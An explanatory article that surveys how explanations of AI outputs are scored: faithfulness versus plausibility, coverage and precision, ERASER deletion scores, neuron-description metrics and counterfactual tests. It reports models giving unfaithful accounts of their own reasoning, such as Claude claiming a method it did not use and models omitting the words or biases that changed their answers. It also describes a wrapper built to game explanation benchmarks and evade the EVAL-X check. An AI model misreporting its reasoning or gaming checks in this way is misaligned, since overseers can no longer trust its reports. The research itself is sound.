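# Thorough or Correct: What Metrics for Explanations Reward

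## What do "thorough" and "correct" mean for an explanation?

An explanation of an AI system's output is an account of why the system produced it. A bank may need one for a refused loan, a doctor for a suggested diagnosis, and a developer for a bug. Models write explanations much faster than people can check them, so researchers score them with metrics, which are formulas, tests or graders that turn an explanation into a number. Developers use these numbers to compare models and sometimes to train them.

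Many of these metrics measure thoroughness, either by counting the factors an explanation names or the checklist items it satisfies, or by recording how complete it looks to a reader. Correctness is harder to measure, partly because people use the word to mean at least three different things.

### What gets scored

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, explains one fact-check in three forms. The claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. A highlight explanation consists of the input words that an algorithm scores as most important to the model's answer. The algorithm might score each word by deleting it and measuring how much the answer changes. Here the highlighted words might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA".

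A natural-language explanation gives reasons in sentences and can include facts that are not in the input. A self-explanation is written by the same model that gave the answer. A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Researchers introduced it mainly to improve answers, but many people now read it as an explanation.

Some explanations cover only a small part of a model, such as a neuron, which is a single unit in a network that responds strongly to some inputs and weakly to others. Researchers label neurons with short descriptions such as "animals". According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025), a good description tells the reader which inputs make the neuron respond and which do not.

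A long answer that explains a subject, such as how a vaccine works, differs from a model's explanation of itself because it makes no claim about the model's own workings. A grader can score whether its content is true and well argued, but not whether it reports those workings accurately.

### Three kinds of correctness, and plausibility

An explanation is factually correct when its statements are true, logically valid when each step follows from what came before, and faithful when it reports the factors that actually produced the model's output. Its plausibility is how convincing a reader finds it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a recent survey, defines a plausible explanation as one that seems logical and coherent to its audience, whether or not it is correct or reflects the model's reasoning.

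Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, criticized researchers for conflating plausibility and faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's real reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge is arguably worse off than with no explanation.

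An explanation can easily have one of these properties without the other. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes part of the computation inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The researchers found two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. Asked how it got 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. The arithmetic in that account is correct and every step follows, but the model did not use that method, as far as the researchers could see. Their own method captures only a fraction of the computation. Strictly speaking, "I carried the 1" is a false statement about the model, so whether an explanation is correct depends on what it is supposed to describe. The same model gave a faithful account of how it worked out the square root of 0.64, but for the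 cosine of a large number it claimed to have run a calculation, and the researchers found no trace of one.

An explanation can also be faithful and false. Suppose a model has learned the error that whales are fish, concludes that whales breathe through gills, and reports exactly that reasoning. The report is accurate and the inference is valid, but the premise is wrong. If the model had instead inferred that whales are fish because they live in water, and reported that, the explanation would still be faithful, but the premise would be true and the inference invalid. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) points out that a wrong prediction can have a faithful explanation. A metric that marks down every explanation of a wrong answer therefore does not measure faithfulness.

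A right answer also doesn't guarantee that the steps leading to it are correct. In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 mathematical solutions in which human annotators had approved every step. They had a language model rewrite one middle step of each so that it no longer followed, and left the rest of the solution, including its ending, unchanged. By "faithfulness", they mean that the steps follow logically and that no essential step is missing. Their definition doesn't concern what happened inside a model.

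People worry most about plausible explanations that leave out the real cause. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was given a text describing an older man sweeping the ground while someone else enters a building, and had to say whether it follows that the man is outdoors. The model put 99.8% of its probability on "neutral", meaning that the text does not settle the matter. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", the model put 93.8% on the answer that he is outdoors. It explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. Most readers would accept that explanation, but it does not indicate that adding "greyish" changed the answer.

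A reader can check an explanation's facts and follow its argument, but cannot check its faithfulness in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. These ratings measure plausibility, which depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that technical vocabulary may persuade a lay reader to accept a diagnosis when a doctor would see that the reasoning is flawed.

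An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and their decisions improve, even though the highlights never show what the model relied on.

Researchers haven't settled on what should replace human ratings. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a paper on text descriptions of a model's internal activity, calls for a check that could refute the explanation. In practice, this means intervening on the model and seeing whether it behaves as the explanation predicts. Sun considers validating such checks an open problem, because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly and different tests give different results. Self-explanations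 can still be useful. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models predicted a given model's behavior with and without its self-explanations, and the explanations helped for every model in the study. For the best models, they corrected about a third of the predictions that had been wrong without them. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that a perfectly faithful explanation is a "unicorn" and that faithfulness comes in degrees.

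### Coverage, precision and F1

Suppose a loan model refused an applicant because of high debts and a recent missed payment. The explanation lists eight reasons, including those two.

Coverage, which statisticians call recall, is the share of what should be mentioned that the explanation does mention. Both real reasons appear, so coverage is 2/2, or 100%. Precision is the share of what the explanation mentions that is correct, which here means that the model really used it. That is 2/8, or 25%. F1 combines the two as a harmonic mean:

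F1 = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage) = 2 × 0.25 × 1 / 1.25 = 0.40

An ordinary average would give this list 62.5%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so F1 is high only when both are high. Assuming the application form has twenty fields, other explanations of the same refusal would score as follows.

| Explanation of the refusal | Coverage | Precision | F1 |
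| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both real reasons and nothing else | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One real reason and nothing else | 50% | 100% | 67% |
| Eight reasons, including both real ones | 100% | 25% | 40% |
| Every field on the application form | 100% | 10% | 18% |

A metric that counts only coverage gives full marks to the exact answer, the list of eight and the whole form, even though copying out the form takes no knowledge of the model. The explanation with a single real reason gets half marks, although everything in it is correct.

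The six surplus reasons may still be true of the applicant, who might have moved house last year and have a short credit history. If all six are true, a fact-checker who compared the list with the applicant's file would find eight true statements out of eight. The list's precision would be 100% if "correct" means true of the applicant, but 25% if it means faithful to the model. A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which kind of correctness it measures.

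The example is simpler than real cases in two ways. Real models weigh many inputs a little, so somebody has to choose a cutoff before counting the reasons. Somebody also has to know the real reasons. A bank can read them off the points in a simple scorecard, but it can't do that with a language model, and it may not even know which omissions to look for. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports a search for features that shifted a model's decisions but were not mentioned in its stated reasoning. The search covered hiring, university admissions and loan decisions, and the loan test used 2,500 synthetic applications. Siegel and colleagues describe findings on the same three tasks, where the unmentioned influences included not only gender, race and religion but also Spanish fluency and the formality of the applicant's writing. These omissions are serious failures of coverage.

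American lending law requires explanations to be both correct and thorough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9* explains what lenders must tell people whom they refuse. The stated reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered, which is a requirement for precision in the sense of faithfulness. A lender that uses a scoring system must also include every principal reason, which is a requirement for coverage, though the comment adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The comment also puts faithfulness ahead of plausibility. If the age of the applicant's car was a real reason, the lender must say so, even though the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness.

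The same arithmetic applies to descriptions of neurons. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to pets, and test it on six pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The description "animal" covers all three pictures that activate the neuron, so its recall is 1, but it also covers the three that don't, so its precision is 0.5. "Dog" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.67. Only "pet" scores 1 on both. Recall alone can't separate "pet" from "animal", but perhaps the most common way to evaluate such descriptions is to show people the inputs that activate a neuron most and ask whether the description fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues prove that this procedure measures only recall. When they made correct descriptions of real neurons too broad, by adding random inputs until each description covered twice as many, recall never fell, but F1 fell in 99.8%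 of cases.

"Comprehensiveness" usually refers to a deletion score, which is the drop in a model's confidence when someone deletes the words that the explanation gave as its reasons. The term is easily confused with coverage. This usage owes much to *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a collection of datasets for testing highlight explanations. *ERASER* also calls a human annotation "comprehensive" when it marks all the evidence for an answer, and recall against such annotations does measure coverage. An explanation can have perfect recall and a deletion score near zero if it marks every sentence that a human would cite but the model relied on something else, so that deleting those sentences barely changes its confidence.

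### Judges, rubrics and the trouble with counting

Long answers and chains of thought often come with no list of the real reasons to check them against, so a grader has to score them. The grader can be a language-model judge, which is a language model that scores or compares models' outputs in place of a human. Mittal and Arike, for instance, had three such judges rate from 0 to 4 how completely a chain of thought covered the reasoning its answer needed.

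A rubric is a list of weighted criteria. A human or model grader checks a response against each one. For an answer about chest pain, one criterion might add points for naming a heart attack as a possible cause, and another might subtract points for recommending a dangerous dose of a drug.

Any of these schemes should give some credit for coverage, because an applicant who hears only about the debts may pay them off, apply again, and be refused again over the missed payment. Coverage is also as good a guide as precision if every explanation of the refusal must list exactly four reasons. Each real reason on the list then adds 50 percentage points to coverage and 25 to precision, so both measures rank explanations in the same order. A list of four with full coverage can't have a precision below 50%.

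Without a limit on length, coverage is no longer linked to correctness. Adding guesses can raise an explanation's coverage, and wrong guesses never lower its score. Most metrics in use don't fix the number of reasons, though some penalize surplus material in other ways, and some graders may notice padding without being told to look for it. When, then, does a measure of coverage stand in for correctness, and when does it hide errors?

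## Do explainable-AI scores penalise explanations that cover too much?

Highlight explanations are the easiest to test, because a computer can delete the highlighted words, run the model again and record what changes. The two best-known scores for them come from *ERASER*, the benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues, and neither has a built-in penalty for surplus words. Limits on the length of the highlight restrict surplus words instead, but only partly.

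### The two ERASER scores

Let s(x) be the probability that a model gives its answer after reading the full text x. Researchers call the highlighted words the rationale. The two scores are:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without the rationale)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(rationale alone)

The answer stays the same throughout, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) spells out in its restatement of comprehensiveness. Higher comprehensiveness is better. For sufficiency lower is better, because a low score means that the highlighted words alone leave the model nearly as confident as the full text did. (Some later papers flip the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better.)

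Suppose a model is 95% confident that a film review is positive. Its confidence falls to 55% if we remove three key words, and to 50%, the chance level for two possible answers, if we remove all the text. It is 90% confident if it reads only the three words.

| Highlight | Confidence without it | Confidence on it alone | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
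| Three key words | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| The whole review | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.45 |

The whole review does better than the three key words on both scores, even though it doesn't show which words mattered and anyone could produce it without running the model.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency don't penalise explanations that cover too much, because both measure a kind of coverage. Comprehensiveness is high when few of the words the model relies on are left outside the highlight. Sufficiency is low, which is the better result, when enough of those words are inside it. Neither score works like precision, because highlighting an irrelevant word doesn't change it.

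With real models, padding an explanation sometimes lowers its score. If a surplus word counts against the model's answer, deleting it makes the model more confident, and comprehensiveness falls. Sufficiency can also drop below zero, which means the model is more confident on the highlighted words than on the full text. DeYoung and colleagues tested LIME, a method that estimates each word's importance by deleting words at random and fitting a simple model to the results. Its average sufficiency was −0.079 on MultiRC, a set of reading-comprehension questions. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) describes a method that chooses a separate highlight length for each text. Its highlights were shorter on average than fixed-length ones, and in most cases more comprehensive. But the penalty in these cases depends on which way the surplus words push the model, so padding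 that doesn't change the model's confidence still goes unpenalised.

Normalizing the scores, a common adjustment, makes the problem easier to see. Models differ in how far their confidence can fall, so *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) introduced scores that are divided by the drop that an empty text would cause. The three key words then get a comprehensiveness of 0.40/0.45, or 0.89, while the whole review gets 1, the maximum, along with a perfect normalized sufficiency.

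*ERASER* includes scores that penalize surplus words, but they compare the highlight with a human annotator's. One of them is intersection over union (IoU), the number of words in both highlights divided by the number in at least one. If the annotator marked three words in a 100-word review, highlighting everything gets a recall of 1 and an IoU of 0.03. These scores measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, and the *ERASER* scores meant to measure faithfulness don't penalize surplus words.

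The two groups of scores rank explanations differently, so researchers can't substitute one for the other. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues found that highlights based on attention weights (numbers inside the model that set how much it draws on each word) agreed with human annotators better than LIME's did. But LIME's highlights had higher comprehensiveness, at 0.187 against 0.129.

### Limiting the length of the highlight

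DeYoung and colleagues offered two ways to control the length of explanations. The simpler way is to have every method highlight the same number of words, set to the average number that human annotators marked in that dataset. A method then can't highlight everything, and each useless word it picks takes the place of a useful one, as with loan explanations that must list exactly four reasons.

The other way is to average over several lengths. The explanation has to rank all the words by importance. The researchers delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn and average the five drops in confidence. They call this average the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC.

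Suppose the film review has 100 words and one method ranks the three key words first. Deleting the top word might lower the model's confidence by 0.15, and the four larger deletions might lower it by 0.40, 0.40, 0.41 and 0.43, for an average of 0.36. Another method ranks the key words between 30th and 40th, so its drops might be 0, 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.43, for an average of 0.09. If the researchers had tested only the 50% deletion, the two methods would have tied at 0.43.

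Averaged scores do separate some methods from a random ranking. On the film reviews, LIME scored 0.187 and a random ranking scored 0.058. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, attention weights scored 0.037, only slightly above the random ranking's 0.034.

Researchers still have to choose the highlight lengths, and the scores are a poor guide to that choice. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, computed both normalized scores at a range of lengths on four datasets. The scores tended to rise as the highlights got longer, but they generally became worse at distinguishing real explanations from random ones, because a long random highlight contains many relevant words by chance. On MultiRC, a researcher who picked the length with the better scores would choose 30% of the text over 20%, even though the scores at 30% are less trustworthy.

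Fixing the length of an explanation can also penalise a correct one. If a model weighed fifty words about equally, even a faithful ten-word highlight has to leave out forty of them. Zhao and Aletras give the example of a sports report in which one method gave all the words similar importance. The method's top 20% of words scored 0.186 on normalized comprehensiveness, while a random 20% scored 0.194. They point out that the low score would be unfair if the model really had weighed the words evenly.

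Their remedy, soft erasure, removes the need for a cutoff. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and soft erasure sets more of those numbers to zero for words that the explanation rates as more important. The soft version of comprehensiveness put real explanations above random ones in 53% of comparisons, against 39% for the ordinary version. However, the formula doesn't rule out padding by itself. An explanation that gave every word the maximum importance would still erase the whole text and receive credit for the full drop in confidence. Preventing this requires fixing the total importance that an explanation can assign, which amounts to a length limit.

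*Normalized AOPC* (2024) identifies a further problem, which affects comparisons between models. The paper builds small artificial models whose reasons are known exactly and gives each one a perfectly faithful explanation. The scores still differed, and they were better for a model that relied on fewer inputs. When one word decides the answer, deleting the top 1% of words can be enough to change it, but when the evidence is spread over the whole text, no ranking can produce a large early drop. In this case the score does penalise a broad explanation, even though the explanation is broad because the model relies on many inputs. The paper proposes rescaling each score between the worst and best values that any ranking could achieve for that model.

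### Raising the scores without better explanations

Even when the length of the explanations is fixed, people can raise both *ERASER* scores without improving the explanations. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) did so in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, using highlights that always covered 10% of the text. Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being useful once people optimize for it.

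Their trick works because a text with words missing doesn't look like a normal text. They trained a second model, the detector, to recognize whether an input was an ordinary text, a set of highlighted words, or a text without its highlighted words. Then they wrapped the detector around the original model, which still handled ordinary texts. If the detector classified an input as highlighted words alone, the system reported 100% confidence in the matching answer. If it classified the input as the remaining text, the system reported 0%.

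On film reviews, the system made the same predictions and gave the same explanations as before, but the comprehensiveness of attention-based highlights rose from 0.18 to 0.89. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the comprehensiveness of another highlighting method rose from 0.03 to 0.73. With the wrapper, randomly chosen words scored 0.65 on the film reviews, higher than the 0.38 scored by LIME, the best method without the wrapper.

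Sufficiency rose much less on the film reviews, by 0.05 on average. The original model was already 86% confident when given only the highlighted words, so there was little left to gain. It was also 78% confident when given only the remaining words, which left a lot of room to raise comprehensiveness. On some other datasets, the wrapped system's predictions got slightly worse. On MultiRC, for example, its F1 with attention-based highlights fell from 71.4 to 70.3.

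People want an explanation of how the model handles ordinary texts, and the wrapped system handles those as the original did, even though it is a new model that loses all confidence when the highlighted words disappear. The problem can also arise without cheating. A model that has never seen a text with many words removed may lose confidence because the text is garbled, so the drop is little evidence of whether the model relied on the missing words.

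Hsia and colleagues also attacked EVAL-X, a set of scores that Jethani and colleagues introduced in 2021 to catch a different kind of cheating. Some systems first select a few words from a text and then classify it from those words alone. Such a system could select a period from reviews it had already classified as positive and a comma from those it had classified as negative, which would encode the answer without giving any evidence for it. EVAL-X uses a separate evaluator model, trained on texts with random words masked, to predict the correct label from the selected words. Since the evaluator can't infer the label from a comma, its accuracy should fall sharply. Hsia and colleagues counted the cheating as detected if accuracy fell by more than 10%.

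They got past it by encoding the answer in words that the evaluator would understand. They compared how often each word appeared in positive and negative reviews. After the model predicted a label, they selected the words in the review that were most typical of that label. This method uses the model's answer and some word counts, but no information about how the model reached the answer.

The trick worked better as the explanations got longer. The evaluator was right 61.5% of the time with one selected word and 77.6% with five, both far enough below the model's own accuracy of 92.5% to count as detection. It reached 83.7% with ten words, which was enough to pass, and 92.4% with a hundred. EVAL-X doesn't penalise length either. If the explanation is the whole review, the evaluator classifies the whole review.

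Someone with a copy of the evaluator could do even better by trying single words until one produced the desired label. Hsia and colleagues also tried this without the evaluator, using four imitations they had trained on the same data. With the imitations, they needed about fifty words to get a passing score for accuracy.

They concluded that neither set of scores is fit to serve as a benchmark, though they didn't rule out that someone might find a good one. Researchers still use the *ERASER* scores. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) includes both among its metrics, which it describes as "widely adopted and recognized in the literature as reliable and effective". It also notes that comprehensiveness naturally rises with the fraction of words deleted.

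Soft erasure and normalized AOPC only partly solve the problem. Soft erasure damages the text more gradually, which its developers argue keeps the input closer to what the model knows. Normalized AOPC makes models comparable but still tests them on texts with missing words. An older method, Remove and Retrain (ROAR), which Hooker and colleagues published in 2019, addresses the damage directly. Researchers delete the words that an explanation ranks highest, retrain the model on the damaged texts, and measure how much its performance drops. The retrained model has been trained on texts with missing words, but as Hsia and colleagues point out, it is no longer the model that the researchers wanted to explain.

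### High-scoring highlights in front of a lawyer

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, tested what such scores mean to a specialist. They trained a language model to predict from the facts of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation (F1 of 0.77), then extracted rationales with two methods, MaRC and ISR.

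MaRC searches for a highlight that is sufficient, comprehensive and compact. Its penalty for length is the square of the average weight that the highlight gives to the words. At the setting used in this study, the penalty is 1 for full weight on the whole text and only 0.01 for full weight on a tenth of it. This is probably the most direct way to penalise surplus words, but the penalty is part of the method that produces the highlight, not the score used to evaluate it afterwards.

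ISR, the method from *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, tries several ways of ranking words and several explanation lengths, and keeps the combination that selects the words whose removal changes the model's prediction most. Both methods aim at something very close to comprehensiveness, so we would expect them to score well on it. MaRC had the highest normalized comprehensiveness in the study, at 0.78. ISR got 0.62, and random highlighting got 0.45.

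Expert A, a legal expert, marked rationales by hand in ten cases where the Court had found a violation. Expert B, also a legal expert, then saw only the rationales from each source and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were enough to conclude that one had occurred. ISR's rationales met neither criterion in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's met neither in seven.

Many of the rationales were barely readable, with fragments such as "stated that, based" and "000.8. on 28". In a Russian housing case, ISR's list consisted mostly of paragraph numbers, initials and parts of dates. Expert A usually marked whole paragraphs or long passages, but MaRC's rationales still covered more text. They came to 5,183 tokens (words or parts of words) over the ten cases, compared with 3,959 for Expert A's, and were less informative to the lawyer.

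An earlier round of the study gives something close to a precision figure. A group of legal experts judged each rationale separately in five other cases. By majority vote, they found that 13 of MaRC's 159 rationales (8%) and 8 of ISR's 170 (5%) supported the outcome. The researchers later dropped this measure because single rationales carried so little information.

The experts' verdicts don't establish that the highlights are unfaithful, because a lawyer can judge only whether they are plausible. The model may have relied on paragraph numbers and fragments of dates, in which case an unreadable highlight could accurately show how a bad model reached its decision. Namazov and colleagues lean towards this reading, since they conclude that the model's reasons differ substantially from those of legal experts, but that conclusion depends on the faithfulness scores being right.

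There are reasons to doubt these scores. The researchers didn't hold length constant when computing the normalized scores, and they say this could have affected the results. When they ran ROAR, which removes the same share of words for every method, highlights based on attention weights did best. MaRC and ISR did only moderately well, and ISR beat MaRC, the reverse of their order on comprehensiveness. Random highlighting also scored high. Deleting randomly chosen words reduced the model's confidence almost half as much as deleting everything, so part of MaRC's 0.78 may come from the damage to the text.

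The main part of the study has only ten cases, all of them violations, and a single expert gave the final verdicts. The researchers also asked three open-weight language models (Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Gemma 2) to make the same judgments as Expert B. Agreement ranged from −0.23 to 0.40, with wide margins of error, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These models are now old, so the result is only weak evidence about current ones.

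### Neuron descriptions, where overreach is measurable

Researchers can check descriptions of single neurons against a list of right answers, which highlight explanations lack, because they can record exactly which inputs activate a neuron. They can then count how often a description is wrong as well as how much it covers. Oikarinen and colleagues used such lists to check the metrics themselves.

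In the example of the pets neuron, recall is the same for "pet" and "animal", but intersection over union (IoU) differs. IoU is the number of pictures that both activate the neuron and fit the description, divided by the number that do at least one of the two. For "animal", that is three pictures out of six.

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
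| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

F1 always ranks descriptions in the same order as IoU, because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two tests that any metric should pass. The missing-labels test starts with a correct description and makes it too narrow by removing each input it covers with a probability of one half. The extra-labels test makes the description too broad by adding random inputs until it covers twice as many, a change that never lowers recall. Both changes make the description worse, so the score should fall. They counted a fall only if it exceeded 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. To pass, a metric's score had to fall for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, on real vision and language models and on simulated neurons.

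Only five of the 18 metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, IoU and F1. Correlation and cosine similarity compare the description with the strength of the neuron's response to each input. AUPRC is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall. These five metrics and six others gave the following results on real neurons.

| Metric | Score fell when the description was too narrow | Score fell when it was too broad | Passed |
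| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation | 99.4% of neurons | 99.9% of neurons | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | No |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | No |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | No |
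| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |

Recall, AUC and top-and-random correlation tend to miss descriptions that are too broad, while precision and mean activation difference tend to miss those that are too narrow. Mean activation difference is the neuron's average response to inputs that fit the description, minus its average response to the rest. Accuracy is poor at detecting both kinds of faulty description.

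Most of the failures are related to how rarely a neuron responds. Suppose a neuron responds to 1,000 inputs out of a million, and a description covers those 1,000 and another 1,000 that it shouldn't. Half of the inputs it covers are wrong, so F1 falls from 1 to 0.67. Accuracy only falls from 100% to 99.9%, because the description correctly excludes the other 998,000 inputs. AUC, which is the chance that the description rates a randomly chosen activating input above a randomly chosen non-activating one (with ties counting half), falls from 1 to about 0.9995. A researcher could easily miss such a small change. For neurons that respond to more than a tenth of all inputs, every metric except recall penalised descriptions that were too broad. But many neurons respond rarely, and some methods for finding interpretable units in a network are designed to look for ones that do.

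A sound metric can fail because of how test cases are chosen, as happens with top-and-random sampling. In this method, half of the test inputs are ones that activate the neuron most, and the other half are random. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic used it to save labor when they evaluated descriptions of language models' internal features. Oikarinen and colleagues drew 25 inputs of each kind in their version. In the example of a million inputs, the description wrongly covers about one in a thousand random inputs, so the sample has about a 2.5% chance of containing even one such error. Correlation passes both tests with ordinary sampling, but it behaves much like recall with top-and-random sampling. Researchers could still oversample the strongest inputs if they corrected for it afterwards.

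People keep measuring recall alone largely because it requires less labeling. If a neuron responds to 50 pictures out of 50,000, a human rater has to look at only those 50 to compute recall, while most other metrics require labels for all 50,000. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest a combination that reduces the labeling: people judge recall on the strongest inputs, and an image or text generator produces new examples of the description to test precision. Using generated examples alone creates the opposite problem, favoring descriptions that are too narrow, because researchers usually treat every other input as a non-example even when some fit the description.

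The researchers got essentially the same results when they repeated the extra-labels test with real broader categories. They did this because real descriptions don't go wrong at random, so adding random inputs may not be a fair test.

The researchers also tested the metrics on neurons whose meaning they already knew, mostly in a model's final layer, where neurons stand for particular answers. They measured how well each metric ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones, on a scale where random guessing scores about 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88, but fell to 0.66 with top-and-random sampling. Recall scored 0.67. F1 and IoU scored 0.81 and precision alone scored 0.80, so combining precision with recall added little on these neurons. The researchers think F1 loses information because it reduces each response to yes or no.

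Passing both tests is only a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passes, for example, but it is sensitive to a neuron's average activity, which has nothing to do with the quality of the description. All 18 metrics also deal only with what makes a neuron respond, not with how that response affects the model's output. The researchers call this perhaps the most significant limitation of their framework. "Pet" can perfectly describe when a neuron responds even if the neuron has no influence on the model's answer.

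## Can a self-explanation pass a test by mentioning everything?

A self-explanation might share no words with the input, so the deletion scores used for highlights don't work on it. Most tests instead change the input in a way that affects the model's output, then check whether the explanation mentions the change. On the best-known of these tests, an explanation that repeats the whole input gets a perfect score. Later tests remove that loophole, but some still give scores that vary with an explanation's length for reasons that have little to do with faithfulness.

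### Insert a word and look for it

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, introduced the counterfactual test. It has three steps:

1. Run the model on a problem and record its answer.
2. Insert a word into the problem and run the model again from scratch.
3. If the answer has changed, check whether the new explanation mentions the word. If it doesn't, count the explanation as unfaithful.

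Siegel and colleagues (2025) give an example of an explanation that passes. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct reads a text about a teacher in a museum who asks her students to be quiet, then judges the statement that she is trying to have her class enjoy a field trip. The model put 100% on "neutral". When the researchers changed "enjoy" to "exultantly enjoy", it put 97.2% on "contradiction" and explained that a request for quiet contradicts the idea of the class exultantly enjoying the trip. The explanation passes because it mentions the added word, which changed the answer. The "greyish building" explanation in the first section fails the same test because it mentions only the sweeping.

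Atanasova and colleagues ran the test on T5-base, a small language model that they had trained to give answers with explanations. They inserted random adjectives and adverbs, and trained a second model to propose insertions that would change the answer. For the worst-scoring setup on each of three datasets, they found an insertion that changed the answer but wasn't mentioned in the explanation for 37%, 52% and 59% of the test problems. They warned against reading these figures as overall rates of unfaithfulness, because the test covers only the influence of inserted words. An explanation that passes therefore isn't necessarily faithful.

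Later work often reports the result as a score where higher is better:

counterfactual test = influential insertions mentioned / all influential insertions

An insertion is "influential" if it changes the model's answer. The score is coverage, with the inserted words treated as the real reasons, and it doesn't depend on what else the explanation mentions. A model that copies out the whole problem as its explanation always mentions the inserted word, so it scores 100%.

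*Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) still uses the test in this form to evaluate the faithfulness of refined explanations, with 20 insertions per problem. Judged by this score alone, a refinement that only lengthened the explanations could look like an improvement.

A version for images has a further weakness. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) removes one object from a photo and checks whether the model's explanations mention it. Its simplest score divides the failures by all the edited photos, including those where the answer stayed the same and the explanation therefore couldn't fail. If 10 edits in 100 change the answer, a model that never mentions any of the objects still scores 90%. Across eight models, the scores were often close to the maximum regardless of the explanations.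 The paper therefore also reports the mention rate among changed answers only. A model that never mentions the removed objects scores zero on this measure, but one that mentions everything still gets full marks.

### Counting the words that didn't matter

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, pointed out the copying trick. They argued that mentions are informative only if explanations mention influential words more often than other words. Their correlational counterfactual test, or CCT, keeps every insertion, including those that leave the answer unchanged, and correlates two numbers. One is 1 if the explanation mentions the word and 0 if it doesn't. The other is the total variation distance (TVD), which measures how far the insertion moved the model's probabilities:

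TVD = ½ × the sum, over all possible answers, of |probability before − probability after|

CCT = correlation between TVD and mention

Total variation distance (TVD), which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.97 for "exultantly" and 0.94 for "greyish". The researchers preferred it to a yes-or-no measure of whether the top answer changes. A word that moves an answer from 49% to 51% can change the top answer, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% doesn't, though its effect is much larger.

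The two tests can disagree badly. These are the results for Llama 2 70B when it answered first and explained afterwards:

| Dataset | Influential words left unmentioned (lower is better) | CCT (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| e-SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA (multiple-choice common sense) | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE (which sentence violates common sense?) | 70.0% | 0.172 |

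The ECQA explanations did best on the counterfactual test and worst on the CCT. They tended to be wordy and to repeat large parts of the question, so they mentioned most inserted words whether or not those words mattered. The model learned this habit from the human-written examples in its prompt, which defend the right option and also refute the wrong ones.

The CCT needs the model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide. The 2025 study by Siegel and colleagues therefore proposed phi-CCT, which replaces TVD with a simple yes or no for whether the answer changed. Let a and b be the numbers of influential words that the explanations mention and omit, and c and d the same numbers for words that changed nothing. Then

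phi-CCT = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

This is the ordinary correlation for two yes-or-no variables. It is 1 when the explanations mention exactly the influential words.

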